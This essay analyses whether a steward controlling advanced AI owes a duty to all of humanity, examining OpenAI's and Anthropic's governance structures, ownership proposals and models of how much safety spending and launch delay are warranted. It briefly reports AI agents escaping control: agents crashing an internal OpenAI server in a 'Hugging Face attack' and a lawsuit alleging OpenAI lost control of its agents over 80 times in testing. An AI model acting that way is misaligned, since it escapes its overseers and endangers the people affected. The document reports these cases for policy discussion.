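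## Whether a steward holding AI for everyone would owe the same duty

A pension fund that worries about AI can write to a regulator, or vote at a company whose founders outvote it. A steward for humanity, which would control advanced AI on everyone's behalf, could simply switch a dangerous system off. Such a steward looks like a universal owner with most of the obstacles removed, and the universal owner's argument seems to carry over:

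1. The steward's beneficiaries, taken together, would bear the whole harm of an AI catastrophe.
2. They could not escape it.
3. The steward can make the catastrophe less likely.
4. The steward has a duty to serve the beneficiaries' interests.
5. So the steward has a duty to make the catastrophe less likely, at least where this leaves the beneficiaries better off overall.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premises about harm and control are more plausible for a steward than for an investor, but the premise about duty is less plausible. A pension trustee already has a legal duty to her members, while no settled law gives anyone a duty to all of humanity.

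### Everyone's losses count

A universal owner counts only $\varphi$, the fraction of a harm that falls on its portfolio. For a steward $\varphi$ is 1, because everyone who suffers the harm belongs to the group it serves. The steward counts harm to the Nigerian farmer as much as harm to the chocolate maker, and it counts a death even if no company loses sales.

The steward also has to count every loss that prevention causes. If a precaution delays a new medicine, the patients who wait for it are beneficiaries, and so are the shareholders whose dividends fall. The steward's condition is therefore $H > L$, where $L$ now covers everyone's losses instead of one company's.

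It is less clear who "everybody" is. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures and missions of leading AI developers. OpenAI aims to benefit "humanity as a whole" and Anthropic works for "the long-term benefit of humanity", but neither phrase specifies how much weight to give people born in 2150. If they are beneficiaries, a steward can't discount their interests at 7% a year as an investor might.

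The beneficiaries also could not escape human extinction or choose a different steward, whereas a fund that fears a crash can move into government bonds and a client who dislikes BlackRock can take her money elsewhere. Courts hold fiduciaries to strict standards partly because the people who depend on them can't easily watch them or leave, and humanity would find both harder than any pension member does.

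A universal owner has a financial motive to prevent the harm because it owns the companies that suffer, but a steward may have the opposite motive. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion by taking a risk whose expected cost to the world is $1 trillion. A founder with 2% of the company gains $2 billion, while the cost, spread over eight billion people, is about $125 each. Universal-owner theory tries to derive a duty from the owner's financial interest, but a steward needs the duty because its interest may conflict with preventing the harm.

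### Control over a source of the risk

The trustee of a $5 billion pension fund might lower the chance of a banking collapse by one in a million. A steward that runs a leading AI developer could do far more. Let $c$ be the share of the total risk that comes from its own systems, $f$ the fraction of that share it can remove, and $\ell$ the fraction of the improvement that rivals' reactions cancel. The total risk falls by

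$$c\,f\,(1-\ell) .$$

If the steward's systems account for a quarter of the risk, the steward can halve that part, and rivals offset 40% of that reduction, total risk falls by 7.5%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10%, it falls by 0.75 percentage points, which is 7,500 times the reduction the pension trustee could achieve.

The value of $\ell$ could also be above 1. If a careful developer pauses and a reckless one takes the lead, the pause makes things worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that when several companies compete, another may fill the gap if one gives up a harmful product. OpenAI addressed this problem in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be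 a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

Leakage is a much weaker excuse for neglecting precautions in the steward's own operations. A steward that contains a model during testing loses little business to rivals. Better containment could have prevented OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, almost regardless of what its competitors did.

### What OpenAI has bound itself to

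OpenAI's Charter makes the boldest claim to stewardship: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A company's statement of principles is unlikely to give eight billion people a legal right against the company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's newer statement, leaves out the word "fiduciary". In it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, accepts a responsibility to minimise harm and to err on the side of caution under uncertainty, but expects the principles to change.

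OpenAI's legal commitments are in a different document, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. It sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI made that change in October 2025, and its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Under the memorandum, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". This is close to a legal duty to humanity, but it exists only "in accordance with Delaware law", so the memorandum doesn't create a new kind of fiduciary. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the business's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

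The business's directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security. OpenAI created this duty through Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, which Laster named in the Meta case as one way around the single-firm rule. So a board can put humanity ahead of its shareholders, at least on some questions, if its charter requires it to.

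The directors still have wide discretion, because the terms exclude profit as a reason but set no limit on acceptable risk. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement, whose stated aim is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A director who sincerely thought an early release would save more lives than it endangered could approve it and remain loyal to that mission.

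It is also not publicly known which decisions count as "safety and security". In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, asks OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's rights. The pace of training is one of the most important decisions, and directors must ignore investors when they set it if it counts, but may weigh investors' returns if it doesn't.

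The evidence on how the structure works is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally requested model delays and met no resistance. But in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

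The two boards also overlap heavily. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), produced by critics of the company, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit solely on the nonprofit's board. The other nine sit on both boards and have to switch between a duty to the mission alone and a duty that includes investors.

### Anthropic's balance

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says this legal form requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. Under Delaware's statute, directors must also balance the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve, so they may give up profit to reduce a risk but rarely have to.

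Anthropic differs in who chooses its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and later a majority. By early October 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The agreement that governs the trust was not public.

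The trustees can elect directors but can't dictate their decisions. A director they elect owes the same duty to balance interests as any other director of the company. The trustees might choose someone who cares a great deal about catastrophic risk, but they can't order her to block a release.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing for Anthropic's share sale that the founders would largely run the company through a special share and, together with employees, could overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave, and considers it a good governance body but not really an AI safety body. For now, a good deal depends on the judgement of the founders, who have the most control and a great deal of money at stake.

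Google DeepMind states a similar mission but belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, so its legal form doesn't require it to put humanity first. Lévesque argues that all three developers resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their structure. The delays that Kolter described are slight evidence against this, though outsiders don't know how long they lasted or what they cost. The structures do change what directors may lawfully do, but if she is right, directors may not use that freedom.

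### If everyone could buy shares

Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead of appointing a steward. Under Open Global Investment, one or more listed companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project and easier to arrange than a new international body.

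His main evidence on fairness is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing. This is a fair point against nationalisation, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal. The risk of extinction, by contrast, has a Gini coefficient of zero, because everyone would lose their life.

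People everywhere already bear that risk, and owning shares in the developer would also give them part of the profit. Ownership would increase their exposure to disasters that people survive, since the shares would probably fall. But it would add nothing to what they lose if humanity goes extinct, so the profit would give them a reason to accept a higher risk of extinction than they otherwise would.

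Votes in proportion to shares make this worse. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise the share price tenfold. Suppose too that each shareholder would need $50,000 to accept that chance of dying. Someone with $1,000 of shares would gain $9,000 and vote against. Someone with $100,000 would gain $900,000 and vote in favour. If there are 99 small shareholders and one large one, the large one wins by 100,000 votes to 99,000. (Richer people usually put a higher price on their own safety, and this one would change sides if she wanted more than $900,000 to accept the danger.)

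Bostrom also allows for shares with different voting rights, such as founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If these shares made up 1% of the company and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. These numbers are only an illustration, and he would ideally spread votes widely as well as profits.

Bostrom's case is better where he expects shareholders to care about more than money. AGI could affect their lives so deeply that they might press the company about those effects too. But the single-firm rule limits what an ordinary company's directors can do about such concerns, so shareholders would have to express them through their votes or write them into the charter. Bostrom suggests a public benefit corporation as one option. He also imagines governments, charities and religious organisations buying shares for people too poor to buy their own. That would help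 those people, provided the institutions asked them what they wanted.

Open Global Investment leaves most of the work of preventing catastrophe to the host government, which could block unsafe products or stop development altogether. The model by itself changes who profits and who votes, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reduce the risk.

### Can anyone owe a duty to all of humanity?

*Fiduciaries of Humanity*, a 2016 book by the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, gives the most developed answer to the objection that a duty to everyone is a duty to no one in particular. The book is about states, not AI companies. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a state holds its powers in trust for the people subject to them, including foreigners, and that states together hold some powers in trust for humanity as a whole. In their view, international law gives states authority over territory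 and people on that condition.

Criddle and Fox-Decent draw on Immanuel Kant's idea that no person may simply impose his will on another. A state imposes its will on people who mostly never agreed to it. They think it can do so legitimately only if it acts on those people's behalf and treats each of them as an equal. They compare the state to parents, who owe duties to children who never chose them.

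Under the theory, when beneficiaries disagree, loyalty requires the state to treat each person fairly and weigh their interests reasonably, not to find one policy that suits them all. Pension trustees already do something similar when they invest for members aged 25 and 80. On this view, the state may choose among many tax policies, but it may not enslave or torture anyone, because no one could regard that as done on the victim's behalf.

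In his 2014 article *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, Seth Davis doubts that the private law of trusts can guide governments at all. A court can enforce a trustee's loyalty because the trustee has identifiable beneficiaries and a fairly definite purpose. Officials have to choose between the public's conflicting interests without such a purpose to guide them. A judge who tells them what loyalty requires may only be imposing her own politics.

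Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raised another problem in their 2016 essay *Fiduciary Political Theory*. A fiduciary has to do the right thing for the right reasons, but much of international law covers only how states behave. A steward for AI would face the same problem, because it is much easier to check whether a developer tested a model than whether its board cared about humanity when deciding to release it.

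Davis's objection is serious for most of what a steward would do. If AI could either raise incomes faster or preserve more existing jobs, a duty to "act for humanity" would hardly help the steward choose. The objection is less serious for extinction or a permanent loss of control, which nearly everyone has reason to avoid. People still disagree about how likely these outcomes are and what they would give up to prevent them. An 80-year-old with cancer may accept a gamble on faster medical progress that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. So a duty to everyone seems coherent as a set of limits, such as no self-dealing and no indifference to catastrophe, but it will not give the steward a complete plan.

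### A steward nobody appointed

A pension trustee is appointed by a legal document, but humanity has not appointed OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's trustees or anyone else to hold AI on its behalf. The history of claims to act as trustee for people who made no such appointment is not encouraging. In 1919 the victors of the First World War described the government of conquered colonies as "a sacred trust of civilisation" and divided the colonies among themselves, mostly without asking the people who lived there.

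Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory doesn't require consent, but it applies to public institutions with the authority to make law for everyone subject to it. A private company with very powerful AI would have a state's power over people without that authority. The theory therefore seems to imply that the company should place itself under public control rather than try to govern well on its own. Altman accepts part of this when he writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves.

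Not being appointed weakens a steward's right to decide more than its duty to take care. Under English trust law, someone who starts managing a trust's property without being appointed can become liable for losses as though he were a trustee. A developer that risks everybody's lives is in a similar moral position, although no court has extended the rule to anything like AI.

### Who could sue

A duty that nobody can enforce gives its beneficiaries little protection. Under each arrangement, very few people could go to court:

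| Who owes the duty | What the law requires | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Loyalty and care towards the mission and the public beneficiaries | Chiefly the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| OpenAI's business directors | Consider only the mission on safety and security; otherwise balance profit and public benefit | The nonprofit, by removing directors; large stockholders; California, under the memorandum |
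| Anthropic's directors | Balance profit, public benefit and the interests of people affected | Large stockholders |
| Anthropic's trustees | Use their power to elect directors in line with the trust's purpose | The company and some long-standing stockholders, under the terms described in 2023 |
| Directors under Open Global Investment | Whatever company law, the charter and regulation require | Shareholders and the host government |

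Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. To sue over a failure to balance interests, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Reaching $2 million would take 4,000 people with $500 of shares each. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, but a government could do so only if it had bought enough shares.

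For a charity, the attorney general normally acts for the beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as the public, "including the people of California and Delaware". Voters elect the attorney general in both states, but California has about half a percent of the world's population and Delaware far less. A farmer in Kenya is just as much a beneficiary of the mission but cannot vote for either attorney general. OpenAI and California could also end the memorandum by written agreement, without anyone else's consent.

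Private plaintiffs have had little success so far. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued for $150 billion over its move away from its original structure. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

California then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards. Bonta endorsed the idea of "public beneficiaries" in 2025, yet the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws on unfair business practices and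 public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and argues that AI developers must work safely "like any business".

### An ordinary duty not to endanger people

Bonta's choice of laws suggests that much of a steward's duty may not depend on being a steward. A factory must not poison its neighbours, even if it never promised to serve them and they own none of its shares. Similarly, if a developer's own system might kill people, the ordinary duty not to endanger others already gives the developer a reason to stop.

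This duty differs from the universal owner's in how much rivals' conduct matters. For a universal owner, leakage can be a decisive reason against restraint, because restraint that rivals fully cancel only loses money. But a company normally can't defend poisoning a river by showing that a competitor would have done it anyway.

Suppose a developer's system carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the developer believes that a rival will otherwise release one with a 3% chance. If releasing first would stop the rival, a universal owner's reasoning favours the release. But every developer can reason this way. If three of them each run an independent 1% risk because they distrust the other two, the combined chance is about 3%, which is the risk each was trying to prevent. A surgeon may impose a small risk to avoid a larger one, but she asks the patient first. A developer without that kind of permission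 has a much weaker claim to make the trade for everybody.

The two duties also differ in whose losses they permit. A universal owner can let one company fail for the good of the portfolio, because the companies are assets and the trustee owes them nothing. A steward's beneficiaries are people, so it can't write off a country as a fund writes off a bad investment, even if doing so would increase the total benefit to humanity.

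A steward's duty would go further than an ordinary business's when the danger comes from somebody else. Suppose a steward's AI could help hospitals everywhere detect an engineered virus that a terrorist might build with a different company's model. An ordinary business has no general duty to offer that help. A steward would have to consider it, and could apply Gosling's tests by asking whether people would be better off and whether it can make enough difference to justify the cost. In this case its duty resembles the universal owner's, except that the steward would count the lives saved as well as the effect on share prices.

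## How much benefit a steward for humanity should give up for safety

A steward that counts lives as well as share prices can justify paying far more for safety than an investor can. To illustrate, take a precaution that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If the world's listed shares are worth $120 trillion, owners who counted only their shares would pay at most 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. A steward who valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million would pay up to

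$$8 \text{ billion} \times 1 \text{ million dollars} \times 0.01 = 80 \text{ trillion dollars}.$$

That is 67 times as much, because the shares come to only $15,000 per person and almost any price put on a life is far higher. Investors do care about their own survival. Someone with $100,000 in shares would pay $1,000 to protect the shares and, at $1 million a life, another $10,000 to protect herself, but her pension fund's accounts include only the $1,000.

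Both totals are upper limits on how much benefit to give up for safety. A precaution that cost the world $5 trillion in lost or delayed benefits would be a bad deal for the shareholders but an excellent one for the steward.

The price of $1 million per life is easy to dispute. US government agencies use about $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Such figures are based on what people give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them would accept certain death in exchange for that sum.

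How much people will pay also depends on how much they have. If the steward used local figures, a Norwegian's life would be valued at many times a Kenyan's, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to everyone. A single figure avoids this problem, but there is no agreed way to set it. At $10 million a life, the same precaution would be worth $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Either way, the calculation treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths and leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

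### When faster growth is worth the danger

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the choice between growth and survival directly. Society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person by a fraction $g$ and carries a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

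$$\delta\, v < g .$$

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so $v$, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. Jones sets growth at 10% a year and tries two made-up levels of risk. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should start using AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should never start.

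When society should stop depends on how quickly $v$ rises as people get richer. Extra money matters less to richer people, so they want more of it in return for risking their lives. At a 1% risk, society should stop once $v$ reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and $v$ reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

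Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at the start or makes life better from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| What AI brings if it works | $\gamma$ about 1 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
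| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, because people who already live comfortably can't gain much more from money. Longer lives change it a great deal, because people would then be risking their lives for more years of life.

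A steward has a reason to be more cautious than these figures suggest. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people would disagree. A steward for humanity probably should disagree too, because the humanity it serves would survive the death of 10% of people.

### Paying for safety work

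In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Counting only people alive now, he concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of them.

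The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. On Jones's assumptions, spending it all would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in decades of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

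Heavy spending is still justified if the risk is larger. With the units corrected, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. A survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median risk estimates of 5% and 10%, depending on how the question was worded, although the researchers were not estimating the risk for one decade. Some cheap measures would be worth buying even at a 1% risk, because the first outside test of a dangerous model should remove far more risk per dollar than spending a full year's GDP would.

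If the steward also counts one future generation the same size as the present one, the corrected baseline rises from zero to about 5% of GDP a year.

### How long to wait

The steward can also give up time by delaying the launch of advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI far beyond human ability, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

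His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40 ,$$

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

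The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. A steward would normally have the option of waiting while researchers made the system safer. Let $P$ be the remaining chance of catastrophe and $r$ the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let $m$ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and $m_1$ the much smaller chance after a successful one. In Bostrom's model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

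$$rP > m(1-P) - m_1 .$$

The left side is the risk that safety work removes. The right side is the loss from people dying before AI could have saved them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and launching then has a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about four years and the remaining risk is 3.4%.

Launching at a 19% risk seems alarming, and the figure is that high partly because Bostrom assumes a high death rate. He sets $m$ at 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live but implies 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. At that rate the best wait would be about 20 years, and the launch would carry a 6% risk. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so on his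 other assumptions the best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years.

Bostrom's more detailed models add the idea that safety work would probably progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore suggests developing AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason to pause earlier. A pause stops the danger from building more capable systems, but not the danger from those that already exist. What researchers learn during the pause makes only the remaining development safer, and little remains late in the process. Whether an earlier or later pause is better depends on how much more researchers could learn from the finished system.

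### The old, the young and people not yet born

The waiting condition gives very different results for different people. The next table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The last row follows Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, in which the downside of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The 0.1% in that row is illustrative.

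| Whose interests count | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 4 months | 48% |
| The average person, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 13 years | 13% |
| The average person, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity as a whole, if only its survival matters | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |

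A pension trustee can partly meet her duty of impartiality by holding shares for younger members and bonds for older ones. A steward of advanced AI has to choose one launch date for everyone, even though an early launch would better serve the old and waiting would better serve the young. Whichever date it chooses, some beneficiaries will die as a result or others will be put in danger.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He rejects the opposing view that a life is complete at around 70, which would give more weight to young people's interest in waiting. His argument is strongest for the sick, who may have no other hope, and weaker for the poor. Jones's model also implies that poor people would accept more danger in exchange for growth, but this is partly because they are poor, and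 a very wealthy steward could help them without risking their lives.

The conflict also shrinks if the steward can deliver some benefits early. Less powerful AI might find treatments for cancer or ageing without the full danger of superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for superintelligence could lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. A steward should therefore try to develop these treatments with less dangerous AI before it asks anyone to give up either treatments or safety.

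Most of these calculations leave out people not yet born. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for this and for ignoring what living people want. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter similarly argued that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve a vote in a "moral parliament" of different views. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but a steward that acted on the narrow view alone would overrule many of the people it claimed to serve.

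Counting every possible future person equally causes the opposite problem. Humanity might last millions of years, so a tiny reduction in risk could outweigh almost any sacrifice by people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on such reasoning, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Barnett (2026) goes further in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* and supports faster AI development for the sake of the billions alive today. He observes that we rarely ask anyone to justify other decisions by their effects over billions of years.

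Placing more weight on the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With $\gamma$ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If AI doubles lifespans, the extra weight raises it from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

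A steward could reasonably treat extinction as much worse than eight billion separate deaths without letting the interests of trillions of possible people override those of the living. That would put its answer somewhere in the lower half of the table. Häggström would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched. Bostrom's surgery analogy also supports asking for consent. Some patients would die during a long campaign to obtain it, which is a reason to start asking early.

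### When a rival keeps going

All these waiting times assume that the steward controls the date. Suppose instead that it is ahead of a less careful rival, and that the first launch decides what happens to everyone. The rival's system would carry a 20% risk of extinction. The steward's carries 10% now, and would carry 8% after six more months of safety work or 4% after two years. The other figures are also invented:

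| What the steward does | Chance that the rival launches first | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launches now | 0% | 10.0% |
| Pauses alone for six months | 5% | 8.6% |
| Pauses alone for two years | 60% | 13.6% |
| Agrees a two-year pause with the rival | 15% | 6.4% |
| Pauses for two years under a law that binds both | 5% | 4.8% |

Pausing alone for two years is the worst choice here, but launching now isn't the best, because the steward can use part of its lead to pause for six months. The two-year pause would be better than the six-month one only if the chance of the rival launching first were below about 29%.

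Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader six months ahead and finds that it can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, though that figure mostly reflects the model's assumptions about catching up. The paper compares this with joint pauses of 24 and 36 months, which would cost a leader its position if it attempted them alone.

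A joint pause is better if each side can check that the other has stopped. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres were idle. He warns that either side might cheat and that accusations of cheating might start a conflict. Companies that agreed to hold back products could face the competition-law problem that asset managers face over coal.

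The rival may have its own reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states and finds that pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The threshold depends on how far apart the two states are. The paper uses 15% as its estimate of the risk. If rivals respond to danger this way, a steward that finds evidence of a serious risk should share it with them, even when it would embarrass the steward.

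Regulation has the lowest total risk in the table, but the steward can't count on getting it. If a law had a 30% chance of passing and the steward fell back on a six-month pause when it failed, the total risk would be about 7.5%, which is still lower than with the pause alone. But a national law wouldn't bind a foreign rival, and Bostrom lists other ways it could go wrong, such as lawmakers exempting military projects or a temporary ban becoming permanent and depriving everyone of the benefits.

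The steward can combine these options. It can pause within its lead while it supports a law. It can also publicly promise to keep pausing for as long as the rival verifiably does the same, and it loses nothing by making this offer if the rival refuses.
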